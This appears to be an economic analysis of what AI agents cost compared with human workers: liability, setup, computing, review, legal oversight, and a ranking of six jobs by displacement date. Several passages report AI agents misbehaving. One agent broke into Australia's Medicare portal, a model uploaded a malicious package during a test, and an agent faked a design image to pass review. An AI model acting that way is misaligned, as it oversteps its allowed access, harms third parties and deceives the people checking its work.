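Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and called on the state to suspend the trial. Instead, the state set up a working group with the board and expanded the program. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the state approved three more pilots in October, which could eventually let AI provide care plans and medicines without human review.

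The newer trials also show a cost that liability insurance may not cover. In trials where the AI diagnoses and treats patients, a serious injury or critical system failure triggers an immediate return to full review by doctors. If the AI had been handling 200 cases a day and a doctor needed ten minutes to review each one, the company would need about 33 hours of doctors' time every day. A mistake by one doctor would not take all the others off work. After a fault in the AI, the company has to pay for backup doctors or accept the lost revenue.

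### Agent incidents in 2026

Utah's trial can't yield much evidence on rare, very large losses. The agent incidents of 2026 offer a little more. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June, and that the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor, but an agent that had changed or leaked records for those three months could have caused a large loss.

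*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a different route to a large loss. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model had been told it was in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. A package in a public repository can reach many companies that have no relationship with the developer, and insurers find this pattern of loss the hardest to diversify.

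Insurers cannot calculate the frequency of incidents from these cases alone. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, but a rate also requires the number of agents that ran without incident. In Anthropic's tests, the developer was running its own model, often on hacking tasks. A claims-processing agent with access to two databases has fewer ways to harm third parties than the agents in those tests.

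Uncertainty about how often serious incidents happen can by itself decide whether an agent is cheaper than a worker. Suppose the worst plausible incident costs $50 million. If it happens once a year in every 10,000 deployments, it adds $5,000 to the expected yearly cost of each deployment. If it happens once in every 1,000, it adds $50,000, and an agent that was cheaper than the $64,800 worker becomes much more expensive. Even if 10,000 deployments ran for a year without such an incident, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would add $15,000 to each. Employers can narrow the range by limiting what an agent can access, since an agent that cannot send money or change records cannot cause most of the largest losses.

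### If developers become liable

Two proposals in the US Congress, neither of which is law, would move part of this cost from the company that uses an agent (the deployer) to the company that built the model (the developer). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

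The draft would help most in a case like the Medicare breach, where an agent harms someone the deployer has never dealt with. It is less clear whether it would help a clinic whose agent renews the wrong prescription, since the patient is the clinic's own customer and the claim may rest on how the clinic set up or supervised the agent. Deployers would presumably still bear the losses their agents cause them, such as deleted files.

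Deployers would not save the whole premium if developers covered the claims, because developers would raise their prices. For example, a deployer might pay $7,000 a year to insure $4,000 of expected third-party claims because the insurer knows little about the model and charges for the uncertainty. A developer that knows its model well might cover the same claims for $5,000. If it added the full $5,000 to its price, the deployer would save $2,000 a year.

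But the developer would also take on the shared risk of all its customers. If the capital for that risk brings the cost to $12,000 per deployment, and the developer passes it all on, the deployer pays $5,000 more than before. The same law could therefore make agents cheaper or more expensive to deploy, depending on whether better information lowers costs more than the extra concentration of risk raises them.

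One argument for making developers liable is that they can fix a fault once for every customer, while a deployer often can't inspect the model. Developer liability would also force the price of an agent to include losses that a small deployer could otherwise escape through bankruptcy. But the deployer decides what the agent may access and who checks its work, and it has less reason to be careful if it doesn't pay for accidents. Splitting liability according to who could have prevented the harm would give both a reason to be careful, but courts would have to determine the cause of each accident, which is slow and expensive.

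How liability affects the order of displacement depends on how developers set their prices. If they charge every customer the same amount to cover liability, a company that uses an agent to sort invoices will help pay for the liability of one that uses an agent to give medical advice. Agents would then be more expensive for low-risk clerical work, and cheaper for high-risk professional work, than if prices reflected risk. Developers could avoid this by charging more for risky uses or forbidding them in their contracts. If a use were forbidden, workers would keep that job however cheap the agent was.

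## Estimating an agent's setup, running and oversight costs

Besides liability, an employer has to pay to connect an agent to its systems, test it, run it and have people check its work. Some of these costs stay the same however many cases the agent handles. An employer pays quasi-fixed costs again for each additional worker, but can set up an agent once and use it for any number of similar cases. The cost per case therefore depends much more on the volume of work for an agent than for a person.

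### Volume and the break-even point

| Cost, in the order it arises | What the employer pays for | Grows with volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement and integration | Legal and security checks, links to databases, written instructions | No |
| Evaluation | Trial runs on past cases before launch | Mostly no; more kinds of case need more tests |
| Computing | The text the agent reads and writes | Yes |
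| Review | People who check the results | Yes, with the share they check |
| Failures | Redoing cases, compensating customers | Yes, with the number of errors |
| Upkeep | Changes and new tests when rules, software or models change | Mostly no |

Suppose a company wants an agent to settle claims. Integration and testing cost $260,000, or about $8,000 a month when spread over three years at 5 percent interest. Upkeep costs another $7,000 a month, so fixed costs total $15,000 a month. Computing costs $0.50 per case, and an employee's time costs $4 to review a case or $7 to do it from scratch. At $7 a case, a new hire who costs $64,800 a year handles about 770 cases a month.

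If *G* is the monthly fixed cost, *h* the cost of a person doing a case, *u* the computing cost, *z* the cost of a review and *s* the share of cases that people review, the agent breaks even at a monthly volume of

$$N = \frac{G}{h - u - s z}$$

| Share of cases reviewed | Computing and review per case | Break-even volume per month | Equivalent in workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.90 | 2,460 | 3.2 |
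| 50% | $2.50 | 3,330 | 4.3 |
| 100% | $4.50 | 6,000 | 7.8 |

These volumes apply to vacancies. Replacing an incumbent saves only $59,700 a year, or $6.45 a case, which raises the break-even volume to about 2,700 cases with 10 percent review and 7,700 with full review. The $0.55 difference matters more with full review because the saving per case is already small.

A company also has more reason to keep an agent once it has paid for the setup. After spending the $260,000, it can avoid only the $7,000 of upkeep, so with 10 percent review it would keep the agent at any volume above about 1,150 cases. But if a better system makes the agent obsolete after a year, the company has to recover the setup cost in twelve months, and the break-even volume for installing the agent doubles to about 4,900 cases.

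These estimates exclude the cost of errors. Suppose the agent gets 5 percent of cases wrong, an uncaught error costs $40, and a reviewer catches every error in the cases they check and redoes each of those wrong cases for $7. The break-even volume rises to about 3,500 cases if a random 10 percent are reviewed and 7,000 if all are. For a fair comparison, the $7 cost of a person handling a case should also include the cost of people's errors. Reviewing one more case costs $4 and has a 5 percent chance of saving $33, an expected saving of $1.65. Full review would pay for itself only if the error rate were above 12 percent or an uncaught error cost more than $87.

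The company gains more by choosing the right cases to review than by reviewing more of them. If it can identify a tenth of cases that contain four-fifths of the errors, perhaps by looking for conflicting documents or large sums, the break-even volume falls from 3,500 to about 2,800.

### Large operations and vendors

High volume helps only if the cases are alike. Suppose $9,000 of the monthly fixed cost is common to all claims, and each type of claim adds $6,000 for its own instructions and tests. With six types, the fixed cost is $45,000 and the company needs about 7,400 cases a month, compared with 2,460 for one type. Agents should therefore become worthwhile first in large, uniform operations.

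Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* gives the example of a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 and spend about 6 percent of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks with computer vision would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. It reports that American companies could profitably automate only 23 percent of vision work, measured by pay, at 2022 wages. Even a company with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work.

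The share rises to as much as 88 percent if vendors serve whole industries at competitive prices. Language-model agents probably need less custom development than those vision systems, because the underlying model can already read and write. But a vendor still can't spread the cost of connecting to one client's records across its other clients.

The cost that remains specific to each client can decide whether small clients buy. Suppose a vendor spreads $12,000 of the $15,000 over fifty clients, but each client's own integration and upkeep still costs $3,000 a month. Each client then pays $3,240 a month and breaks even at about 530 cases a month. If all the clients use the same records software and the client-specific cost falls to $500, each breaks even at about 120 cases.

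The agent would then be cheap for a client with 300 cases a month, but that is about two-fifths of one person's work, so the client might not cut any jobs. Vendors can therefore spread agents to small employers faster than the agents displace workers there.

### Paying workers to train their replacement

Written instructions rarely contain everything an agent needs, and the best source for the rest may be the worker it will replace. In April 2026 Meta installed software that recorded employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and screens to train its AI systems, while it was cutting about 10 percent of its workforce. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition against the program, and Meta had scaled it back by June. *Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026) models what it costs to get workers to cooperate.

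The analysis builds on a standard theory of wages, in which an employer who cannot watch staff constantly pays them enough to make losing the job painful. In this version, a worker can shirk, cooperate with the AI system's training or obstruct it. An obstructing worker does the job normally but gives the system little to learn from, for instance by dealing with customers on unrecorded channels.

Let *c* be the monthly cost of effort to the worker, *λ* the monthly rate at which the employer catches shirkers, and *V* the value to the worker of having the job rather than being unemployed. Shirking saves *c* but risks losing *V* at rate *λ*, so the worker makes an effort only if *V* is at least *c*/*λ*. Now let *θ* be the monthly rate at which a cooperating worker completes the training and loses the job. A shirker avoids that loss, so the condition becomes

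$$V \ge \frac{c}{\lambda - \theta}$$

Suppose *c* is $3,000, the employer takes two months on average to catch a shirker (*λ* = 0.5), and training takes ten months on average (*θ* = 0.1). The job now has to be worth $7,500 to the worker instead of $6,000. At an interest rate of 0.5 percent a month, the wage has to rise from $3,030 to about $3,790. The worker is better off than without AI, even though the job will end.

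Faster training raises the wage the employer has to pay. If training takes four months, the wage has to double to $6,060, so the employer may prefer to train the agent slowly. Obstruction also limits the speed of training, because the worker does better by obstructing if the agent learns faster than the employer can detect it.

A bonus on completion avoids both problems. If the employer promises to pay $6,000 when the training is finished, the worker loses nothing by finishing it, and the wage can stay at $3,030. The higher wage would have cost about $7,600 over ten months. But workers have reason to doubt the promise, because the employer can avoid paying by denying that their cooperation completed the system.

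The bonuses are small compared with the rest of the setup cost. Paying $6,000 to each of eight workers would raise the break-even volume in the claims example from 2,460 to about 2,700. At 6,000 cases a month with 10 percent review, each month of delay costs the company about $30,000 in lost savings, so the bonuses are worth paying if they bring completion forward by two months.

Gans and Landry also show how a job can disappear without an agent taking over the work. If training would be fast, the employer may hire nobody because it is unwilling to pay the higher wage, and then the system never learns. A forecaster who counts jobs that employers never opened as displacement would have to exclude these cases.

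Direct evidence on obstruction is limited. Gans and Landry cite a survey in which 91 percent of full-time American workers named at least one step they could take to limit the data their employer records about their work. Harvard D3, a research institute at Harvard, describes an experiment in which some of the 971 participants saw a video explaining that AI can learn from such data. Of those who saw it, 41 percent refused to share their past survey answers for $10, compared with 25 percent of the others. Refusing to sell survey answers carries no risk of dismissal, so obstruction at work may be less common.

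Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Labor, Despite AI*, go further and assume that AI always needs data from workers. In their model, even a 90 percent fall in adoption costs over 20 years does not cause widespread displacement, partly because workers remain valuable as a source of data. That result depends heavily on how much fresh data future agents need, and the companies in the study adopted AI in 2021 and 2022, before agents were in common use. But the assumption is reasonable for maintaining an agent at a single employer, because somebody has to work out how to handle the first new cases when a rule changes.

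### What computing costs

The $0.50 in the example is enough for one of the best models to handle a fairly short case. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A token is a piece of text, on average a little shorter than an English word. At these prices, an agent that reads 40,000 tokens of documents and writes 4,500 tokens of reasoning and correspondence would cost $0.50.

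Harder work can cost far more. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model, at maximum effort, cost $26.54 and took 44 minutes per task on the firm's main benchmark index. At that price, the agent would not be worthwhile for $7 cases at any volume.

The models that Artificial Analysis compares with Fable have a median price a quarter of Fable's, and the median amount of text they write is also about a quarter of Fable's. The output of a model at both medians would therefore cost about a fifteenth as much, but the model would be much less capable. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already not worth paying for on many tasks.

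Computing can now cost more than pay. In Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026), Nvidia vice president Bryan Catanzaro said that computing for the applied deep learning team cost far more than its employees. Uber had used up its AI budget for the year by April. According to Fortune (2026), it then reportedly capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee. Landymore (2026), in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*, mentions heavy users with monthly bills above $150,000.

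These figures are weak evidence that agents cost more than the workers they could replace, since none of them relates spending to finished work. A deep learning team probably needs a lot of computing no matter who does the work, and some companies encouraged employees to use as much AI as possible. Uber's cap amounts to $18,000 a year, well below the cost of an employee, and covers tools its employees use.

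A forecaster needs to know how many tokens an agent uses on each case as well as the price per token. If the price halves but the agent uses three times as many tokens, the cost per case rises by half. The total should also include the cost of failed attempts and repeated checks.

### How often agents fail

The amount of review an agent needs depends on how often it fails, and the failure rate has fallen quickly on some kinds of work. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a client would find the agent's work at least as good as a paid professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, and in November 2026 Anthropic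 reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

Even at 41.3 percent, a client would have to check every project. Trying the agent first can still save money if the client pays a person only when the agent fails. With a success rate of *p*, this is worthwhile when

$$p\,h > u + z$$

An agent can become worth using while it still fails on most projects. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project and the agent uses $150 of computing, the limit that the Center for AI Safety set for Fable 5. At a 41.3 percent success rate, the client saves an average of $248 in freelancers' fees, so trying the agent saves money overall if checking its work costs less than $98. At 15.8 percent, the client saves only $95 in fees, which doesn't cover the computing.

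The Center for AI Safety found that using AI to check agents' work made the agents look much better than they were. An automated judge calibrated on older models accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's, while human judges accepted 6.3 and 8.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design. A reviewer could catch this only by opening the 3D model, which takes time and the right software. AI critics were more useful for sending poor work back for revision before a person saw it.

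The Center also found that agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. A forecaster therefore can't assume that short jobs need less review.

The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. These tasks require a model to gather context and use tools, as an employee would (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The leading models scored 65 percent on average in October. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that in November Fable 5.2 scored 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65 percent, but none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task.

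The share of an agent's work that is ready to use depends on how its errors are spread across reports, so it can differ from an average score of 82 percent. If every report has a few serious flaws, a person has to read and repair them all. If 82 percent of reports are perfect and the rest are useless, the employer can use most of them unchanged, provided that it can tell which ones are perfect.

Both tests cover varied, open-ended work, and an agent may do much better on routine claims. The best estimate of its error rate comes from testing it on the employer's own past cases. If reviewers check 400 of them at $4 each and find 20 errors, the error rate is 5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 8 percent. In the claims example, full review would pay for itself at an error rate of 12 percent. The whole interval is below that, so the $1,600 test is enough to rule out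 full review.

### How many agents one person can check

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, imagine agents that close a company's monthly books at 80 percent of a bookkeeper's quality, with one person catching the remaining errors across fifty agents. An employer would then have good reason to eliminate the bookkeepers' jobs and keep a small team to handle exceptions. Gupta and Kumar assume the one-to-fifty ratio and give no evidence for it.

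If each agent does one person's work, the number of agents that one person can oversee is

$$\text{agents per reviewer} = \frac{1}{s t + b g}$$

Here *s* is the share of cases the person reviews, and *b* is the share they have to repair. A review takes a fraction *t* of the time needed to do the case from scratch, and a repair takes a fraction *g*. A person who reviews the work of fifty agents can give each one 2 percent of a bookkeeper's working time, or about three hours a month.

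In the claims example, reviewing a case takes four-sevenths as long as doing it. Leaving out repairs, one person could oversee about 17 agents when reviewing 10 percent of cases, but fewer than two when reviewing all of them. To oversee 50 agents, that person could review only 3.5 percent of cases.

The bookkeeping example is harder to defend. If 80 percent quality means that a fifth of the work is wrong, and fixing it takes as long as doing it properly, one person can keep up with only five agents, even if finding the errors takes no time. One person could keep up with fifty agents only if repairs took a tenth of that time. In Alibaba's customer service experiment, people had to step into about 65 percent of chats. If each intervention took as long as a whole chat, one person could support only one or two agents.

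A much lower ratio of agents to reviewers could still eliminate most of the jobs at a large employer. With five agents per reviewer, a company with fifty bookkeepers would need ten people, and oversight would cost about $13,000 per agent instead of $1,300. A company with one bookkeeper would still need someone to check the books. Gupta and Kumar are therefore probably right about the direction, at least for large operations, but too optimistic about the cost. Their displacement score combines AI capability with expected speed of adoption and leaves out the cost of oversight.

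Reviewers may also become less careful as agents improve. Suppose an agent gets 10 percent of cases wrong and reviewers catch 90 percent of the errors, which leaves 1 percent of cases wrong. If a better agent gets only 5 percent wrong, but reviewers trust it so much that they skim the results and catch only 30 percent of the errors, 3.5 percent of cases are left wrong.

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model workers who divide limited time between doing each project well and completing more projects. In their model, better AI always increases output if workers judge the AI correctly. If they overestimate it, better AI can reduce total output over some range because they cut their effort too far. If they underestimate it, output still rises, but more slowly.

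This is a theoretical result, and Qi and Wang do not measure how often it happens. An employer can test its own reviewers by inserting cases with known errors and counting how many they catch. If the catch rate falls, the employer should lower the number of agents per reviewer.

### Legal minimums for oversight

In some jobs, the law limits how far an employer can cut oversight. The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk uses, which include screening job applicants, scoring people's creditworthiness and deciding who gets public benefits. The supplier must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The organization using it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Routine uses such as sorting invoices generally fall outside these rules.

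These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The European Parliament and the member states have since backed new dates of December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A forecast for 2027 should therefore include little or no cost from these duties, apart from the cost of preparing for them.

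The Act does not generally require a person to check every result. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera to a database, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU data protection law, which already applies, also gives people a right to human intervention in many fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. A lender that refuses loans automatically must therefore have someone who can reconsider a refusal, however few errors its system makes.

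Having a qualified person available is mostly a fixed cost. If this takes up half of a post that costs $64,800 a year, fixed costs in the claims example rise by $2,700 a month, and the break-even volume with 10 percent review rises from 2,460 to about 2,900 cases. The expense would be negligible for a large bank, but a small lender with 300 applications a month would pay $9 per application, more than the $7 it costs to have a person handle the whole case.

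## Combining the estimates into a ranking of jobs

The ranking compares six jobs: a freelance copywriter, a junior programmer at a large firm, a call-center worker at a contractor with high turnover, an overnight worker on an answering desk, the only bookkeeper at a small firm, and a family doctor whose duties include renewing prescriptions. For each job, the calculation compares the yearly cost of the person with the yearly cost of getting the same work done with an agent, including the cost of any work people would still have to do. Pay comes mostly from published figures. Nearly everything else is an assumption, so the results illustrate the method, and an employer's real numbers would be better inputs.

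### Pay and turnover

The median customer service representative earned $21.53 an hour in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives*. In business support services, the industry that includes call-center contractors, the median was $17.68, or about $36,800 for a full-time year. Using the occupation's overall median would overstate pay at the contractor by more than a fifth.

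The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* gives a median salary of $50,670 for bookkeepers, and its *Physicians and Surgeons* gives $244,180 for family doctors. For the answering desk, Wagedex's *Switchboard Operators, Including Answering Service Salary* repeats the Bureau's median of $38,630. The programmer's salary is the $81,535 that employers expected to pay 2026 computer science graduates, according to NACE's *Salaries Expected to Climb for Class of 2026 Grads Despite Flat Hiring* (2026).

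The calculation assumes that a client buys $60,000 of copy a year from one freelancer and that the overnight worker gets 10 percent extra. These amounts have to be assumed because the Bureau of Labor Statistics' wage survey leaves out the self-employed and, according to the technical note to the Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), extra pay for night shifts. For comparison, employed writers earned a median of $73,690 in May 2023, according to the Bureau's *Writers and Authors*.

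Turnover rates are harder to find. The Bureau expects 289,500 openings a year for 2,666,000 customer service jobs, or 11 percent. That is closer to a minimum turnover rate for a single employer, because the figure includes openings left by people who change occupation or stop working, but not by those who move from one call center to another. The assumed yearly rates are 50 percent at the call center, 30 percent at the answering desk, 25 percent for junior programmers, 12.5 percent for bookkeepers and 8 percent for doctors. Dividing one by the rate gives the expected stay in years, from two at the call center to twelve and a half for doctors.

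### Six jobs and six agents

Amounts are in dollars per year unless the row gives a one-time cost. The totals depend on the rows marked "assumed", which contain no published figures for these jobs.

| | Copywriter | Junior programmer | Call-center worker | Night desk | Sole bookkeeper | Family doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay or fee | 60,000 (assumed) | 81,500 | 36,800 | 38,600 | 50,700 | 244,200 |
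| Night premium (assumed) | – | – | – | 3,900 | – | – |
| Payroll tax | – | 6,200 | 2,800 | 3,300 | 3,900 | 15,000 |
| Health insurance (assumed) | – | 12,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| Malpractice premium (assumed) | – | – | – | – | – | 12,000 |
| Hiring and training, one-time (assumed) | – | 25,100 | 4,200 | 4,100 | 11,700 | 100,000 |
| Hiring and training, per year | – | 7,100 | 2,300 | 1,400 | 1,800 | 11,000 |
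| **Break-even cost, vacancy or renewal** | **60,000** | **106,800** | **46,900** | **54,200** | **64,400** | **294,200** |
| Exit cost, one-time (assumed) | 0 | 15,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 60,000 |
| **Break-even cost, incumbent** | – | **95,500** | **43,800** | **52,100** | **61,700** | **276,600** |
| Agent's setup and upkeep (assumed) | 2,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | In the fee |
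| Computing or vendor's fee (assumed) | 2,000 | 24,000 | 5,800 | 3,800 | 3,000 | 9,100 |
| Review (assumed) | 20,000 | 63,000 | 1,400 | 1,100 | 6,000 | 600 |
| Insurance and uninsured losses (assumed) | 2,000 | 5,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,000 | In the fee |
| People for work the agent leaves (assumed) | 0 | 0 | 16,400 | 10,800 | 47,500 | 285,700 |
| **Total with an agent** | **26,000** | **98,000** | **27,100** | **20,700** | **62,500** | **295,400** |
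| Saving on a vacancy or renewal | 34,000 | 8,800 | 19,800 | 33,500 | 1,900 | −1,200 |
| Likely form of displacement | Contract not renewed | Vacancies left unfilled | Dismissals and unfilled vacancies | Dismissals and unfilled shifts | Post lapses when the bookkeeper leaves | None at this price |

For the copywriter, most of the agent's cost is editing. The client's staff, at $50 an hour, spend an assumed 400 more hours a year editing the agent's drafts than they would spend on a freelancer's. Setup and computing cost 7 cents per dollar of fees, within the range of 3 to 30 cents that Ramp's payment data suggested.

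Review matters even more for the programmer. A senior engineer who costs $105 an hour spends twelve more hours a week, fifty weeks a year, checking the agent's code than a junior's code would need. This brings the agent's total cost to $98,000, which is less than the cost of a new hire but more than the cost of keeping a current programmer. The table also leaves out the value of having juniors to promote. If a junior has an even chance of filling a senior post that would otherwise cost $60,000 to fill, that chance is worth about $8,500 a year over four years, which would cancel nearly all of the agent's saving over a new hire.

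The AI call-center agent takes 14,600 calls a year at 40 cents each and passes 35 percent of them to people. If it passed on 65 percent, as in Alibaba's customer service experiment, the saving would fall from $19,800 to $5,700.

The night desk gets two calls an hour, as in the earlier example, and about $36,600 of the yearly pay and payroll tax pays for time spent waiting for calls. The agent costs $1 a call, and ten sites share a backup desk that needs a fifth of the original staff. This assumes that the sites could not have shared a desk without the agent.

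The agent does only half of the bookkeeper's job. According to the Bureau, bookkeepers record transactions and produce reports, but they also prepare bank deposits, make purchases, run payroll and follow up on overdue bills, often in contact with clients. An outside bookkeeper does the other half for $50 an hour.

Renewals are a much smaller part of the doctor's work. The Bureau's list of duties also includes taking medical histories, examining patients, ordering tests and planning treatment. An assumed 2,280 renewals a year at two minutes each would take 76 hours, or 4 percent of the working year. If an agent charged $4 a renewal, Doctronic's price in Utah, and a doctor still saw a third of the cases, each renewal would cost about $5.70, compared with $5.20 when the doctor handles them all. Even at a lower price, a medical group would need about 38 doctors for the time saved to add up to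 one post.

### Ranking by exposure and by cost

*Working with AI* (2025), by researchers at Microsoft, gives every group of occupations an exposure score. The researchers matched conversations with Microsoft's Copilot to the activities in each occupation. They then scored how widely people used AI for those activities, how often it completed the task, and how much of the activity it could cover. The scores below are for broad groups, so the bookkeeper has the average score for all financial clerks and the doctor has the same score as nurses.

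The cost ranking orders jobs by the saving as a percentage of the break-even cost for a vacancy or renewal. A percentage is more useful than a dollar amount because it shows how wrong the agent's estimated cost could be before the answer changes.

| Job | Exposure score | Rank by exposure | Saving with an agent | Rank by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copywriter | 0.38 | 1 | 57% | 2 |
| Call-center worker | 0.33 | 2 | 42% | 3 |
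| Night desk | 0.30 | 3 | 62% | 1 |
| Junior programmer | 0.29 | 4 | 8% | 4 |
| Sole bookkeeper | 0.24 | 5 | 3% | 5 |
| Family doctor | 0.13 | 6 | −0.4% | 6 |

The night-desk worker moves from third to first, because an exposure score measures what a worker does and this worker is mostly paid to wait. That moves the copywriter and the call-center worker down one place each. The cost of editing also lowers the estimate for the copywriter, and the calls that people still have to take lower it for the call-center worker. In dollars, the copywriter and the night-desk worker are nearly equal.

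The order of the other three jobs stays the same, but the gaps between jobs change greatly. The night desk and the programmer have almost identical exposure scores, yet the agent saves 62 percent in one job and 8 percent in the other. A forecaster with only the exposure scores would expect agents to displace both jobs at about the same time.

The ranking also depends on the exposure index. According to CBS News, a list that Anthropic published in 2026 ranks programmers first, with 75 percent of their tasks exposed, and customer service representatives second, with 70 percent. On that index, the programmer would rank ahead of the call-center worker before costs are included and behind afterward, mainly because review is more expensive for programming.

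Adding a forecast of adoption doesn't necessarily improve the ranking. Gupta and Kumar multiply AI's capability on each task by how much of the workflow an agent can cover and by how fast companies in the region adopt agents. But they use the same adoption rate for every task in a given region and year, so it cannot change the order of the jobs. They also rank judges near the top, and they lower a task's score by 30 percent if its description contains words such as "prescribe" or "certify". That reduction is too small if the law requires a person to do the task and too large if it doesn't.

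Microsoft's researchers warn against reading their scores as forecasts of job losses. They cite cash machines, which took over a core task of bank tellers but made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and employed more tellers. The cost ranking has the same limitation, since it compares ways of doing a fixed amount of work. If cheap copy leads a client to publish ten times as much, the client may need more editors. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* finds no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022, although hiring of younger workers may have slowed.

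### From a ranking to dates

If an employer stops replacing people who leave, and a fraction *k* of the remaining staff leave each year, the number of years until half the posts are empty is

$$t = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-k)}$$

This takes about two years with 30 percent turnover and about eight years with 8 percent. The dates below assume that employers start work on their agents in January 2027 and stop hiring for these jobs that July, after six months of setup and testing.

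| Job | Assumed yearly turnover | Years until half the posts are empty | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copywriter | – | – | First renewal after July 2027 |
| Call-center worker | 50% | 1.0 | July 2028 |
| Night desk | 30% | 1.9 | June 2029 |
| Junior programmer | 25% | 2.4 | December 2029 |
| Sole bookkeeper | 12.5% | 5.2 | September 2032 |
| Family doctor | 8% | 8.3 | None, unless the agent gets cheaper and does far more of the job |

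The bookkeeper's date has a different meaning because there is only one post. It means there is an even chance that the bookkeeper will have left by September 2032.

Agents replace programmers and bookkeepers only as workers leave, because keeping a current worker costs less than using an agent. At the call center and the night desk, the agent is cheaper than even current workers, so the dates for those jobs are probably too late. The call-center contractor loses about $17,500 a year on each worker it keeps, and severance costs only $1,500, so dismissing a worker is cheaper than waiting more than about a month for them to resign. A contractor that bills its client by the hour has less reason to dismiss workers quickly.

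The call center would still need about 38 percent of its original staff to handle escalated calls and check the agent's work, and the night desk would still need about 22 percent. The large firm would need one more senior engineer to handle the agent's code for roughly every three junior posts that the agent replaced.

Constant turnover is also a simplification. Employers reported 5.2 million separations in October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026). With about 155 million wage and salary jobs, that is 3.3 percent a month or 40 percent a year. If everyone were equally likely to leave, half of all workers would have been in their jobs for less than 20 months. The actual median was 4.1 years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median tenure with current employer was 4.1 years in January 2026*. So a minority of people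 who change jobs often must account for much of the turnover.

Shrinking a workforce by not replacing people who leave takes much longer when turnover is uneven. Suppose a company has 100 workers and 30 percent annual turnover, but 25 of them leave at a rate of 90 percent a year and the other 75 at 10 percent. After one year, 70 remain, as the simple formula predicts. But by then nearly all of the high-turnover group has gone, so reaching 50 takes almost four years instead of two.

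People also quit less when other employers stop hiring. EconoTimes' *Median U.S. Job Tenure Rebounds to 4.1 Years in January 2026* (2026) reports that average hiring and quitting rates both fell in 2025. If all call centers stopped hiring, workers could no longer leave one for another, and turnover at the contractor would drop toward the 11 percent who leave the occupation each year. At that rate, halving the workforce would take about six years. A forecaster can therefore use an employer's own turnover when one company acts alone, but should use exits from the occupation when many companies act together. For bookkeepers, those exits are 9.4 percent a year, so halving the workforce would take about seven years.

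The assumption that employers replace nobody who leaves is extreme. The Bureau expects employment of customer service representatives to fall by only 5 percent between 2025 and 2035, and bookkeepers by 6 percent, so it expects employers to refill almost every post. Recent vacancies don't suggest a general halt to hiring either. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that openings jumped in October in fields vulnerable to AI, led by finance and professional services, although the hiring rate held steady. If an employer with 30 percent annual turnover replaces half of the people who leave, its workforce takes 4.3 years to halve.

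### Which assumptions change the order

The next table repeats the calculation four times, with one change each time. "Price" means the cost of computing or the vendor's fee. In the last column, workers in the job have no health insurance, and neither do the backup staff and reviewers who do the same job. Doubling insurance also doubles the losses the policy does not cover. That calculation assumes that a quarter of the $4 renewal fee goes toward claims.

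| Saving with an agent | Original | Review time halved | Insurance doubled | Price halved | No health premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night desk | 62% | 63% | 58% | 65% | 59% |
| Copywriter | 57% | 73% | 53% | 58% | 57% |
| Call-center worker | 42% | 44% | 39% | 48% | 40% |
| Junior programmer | 8% | 38% | 4% | 19% | −3% |
| Sole bookkeeper | 3% | 8% | −0.2% | 5% | −11% |
| Family doctor | −0.4% | −0.3% | −1.2% | 1% | −0.6% |

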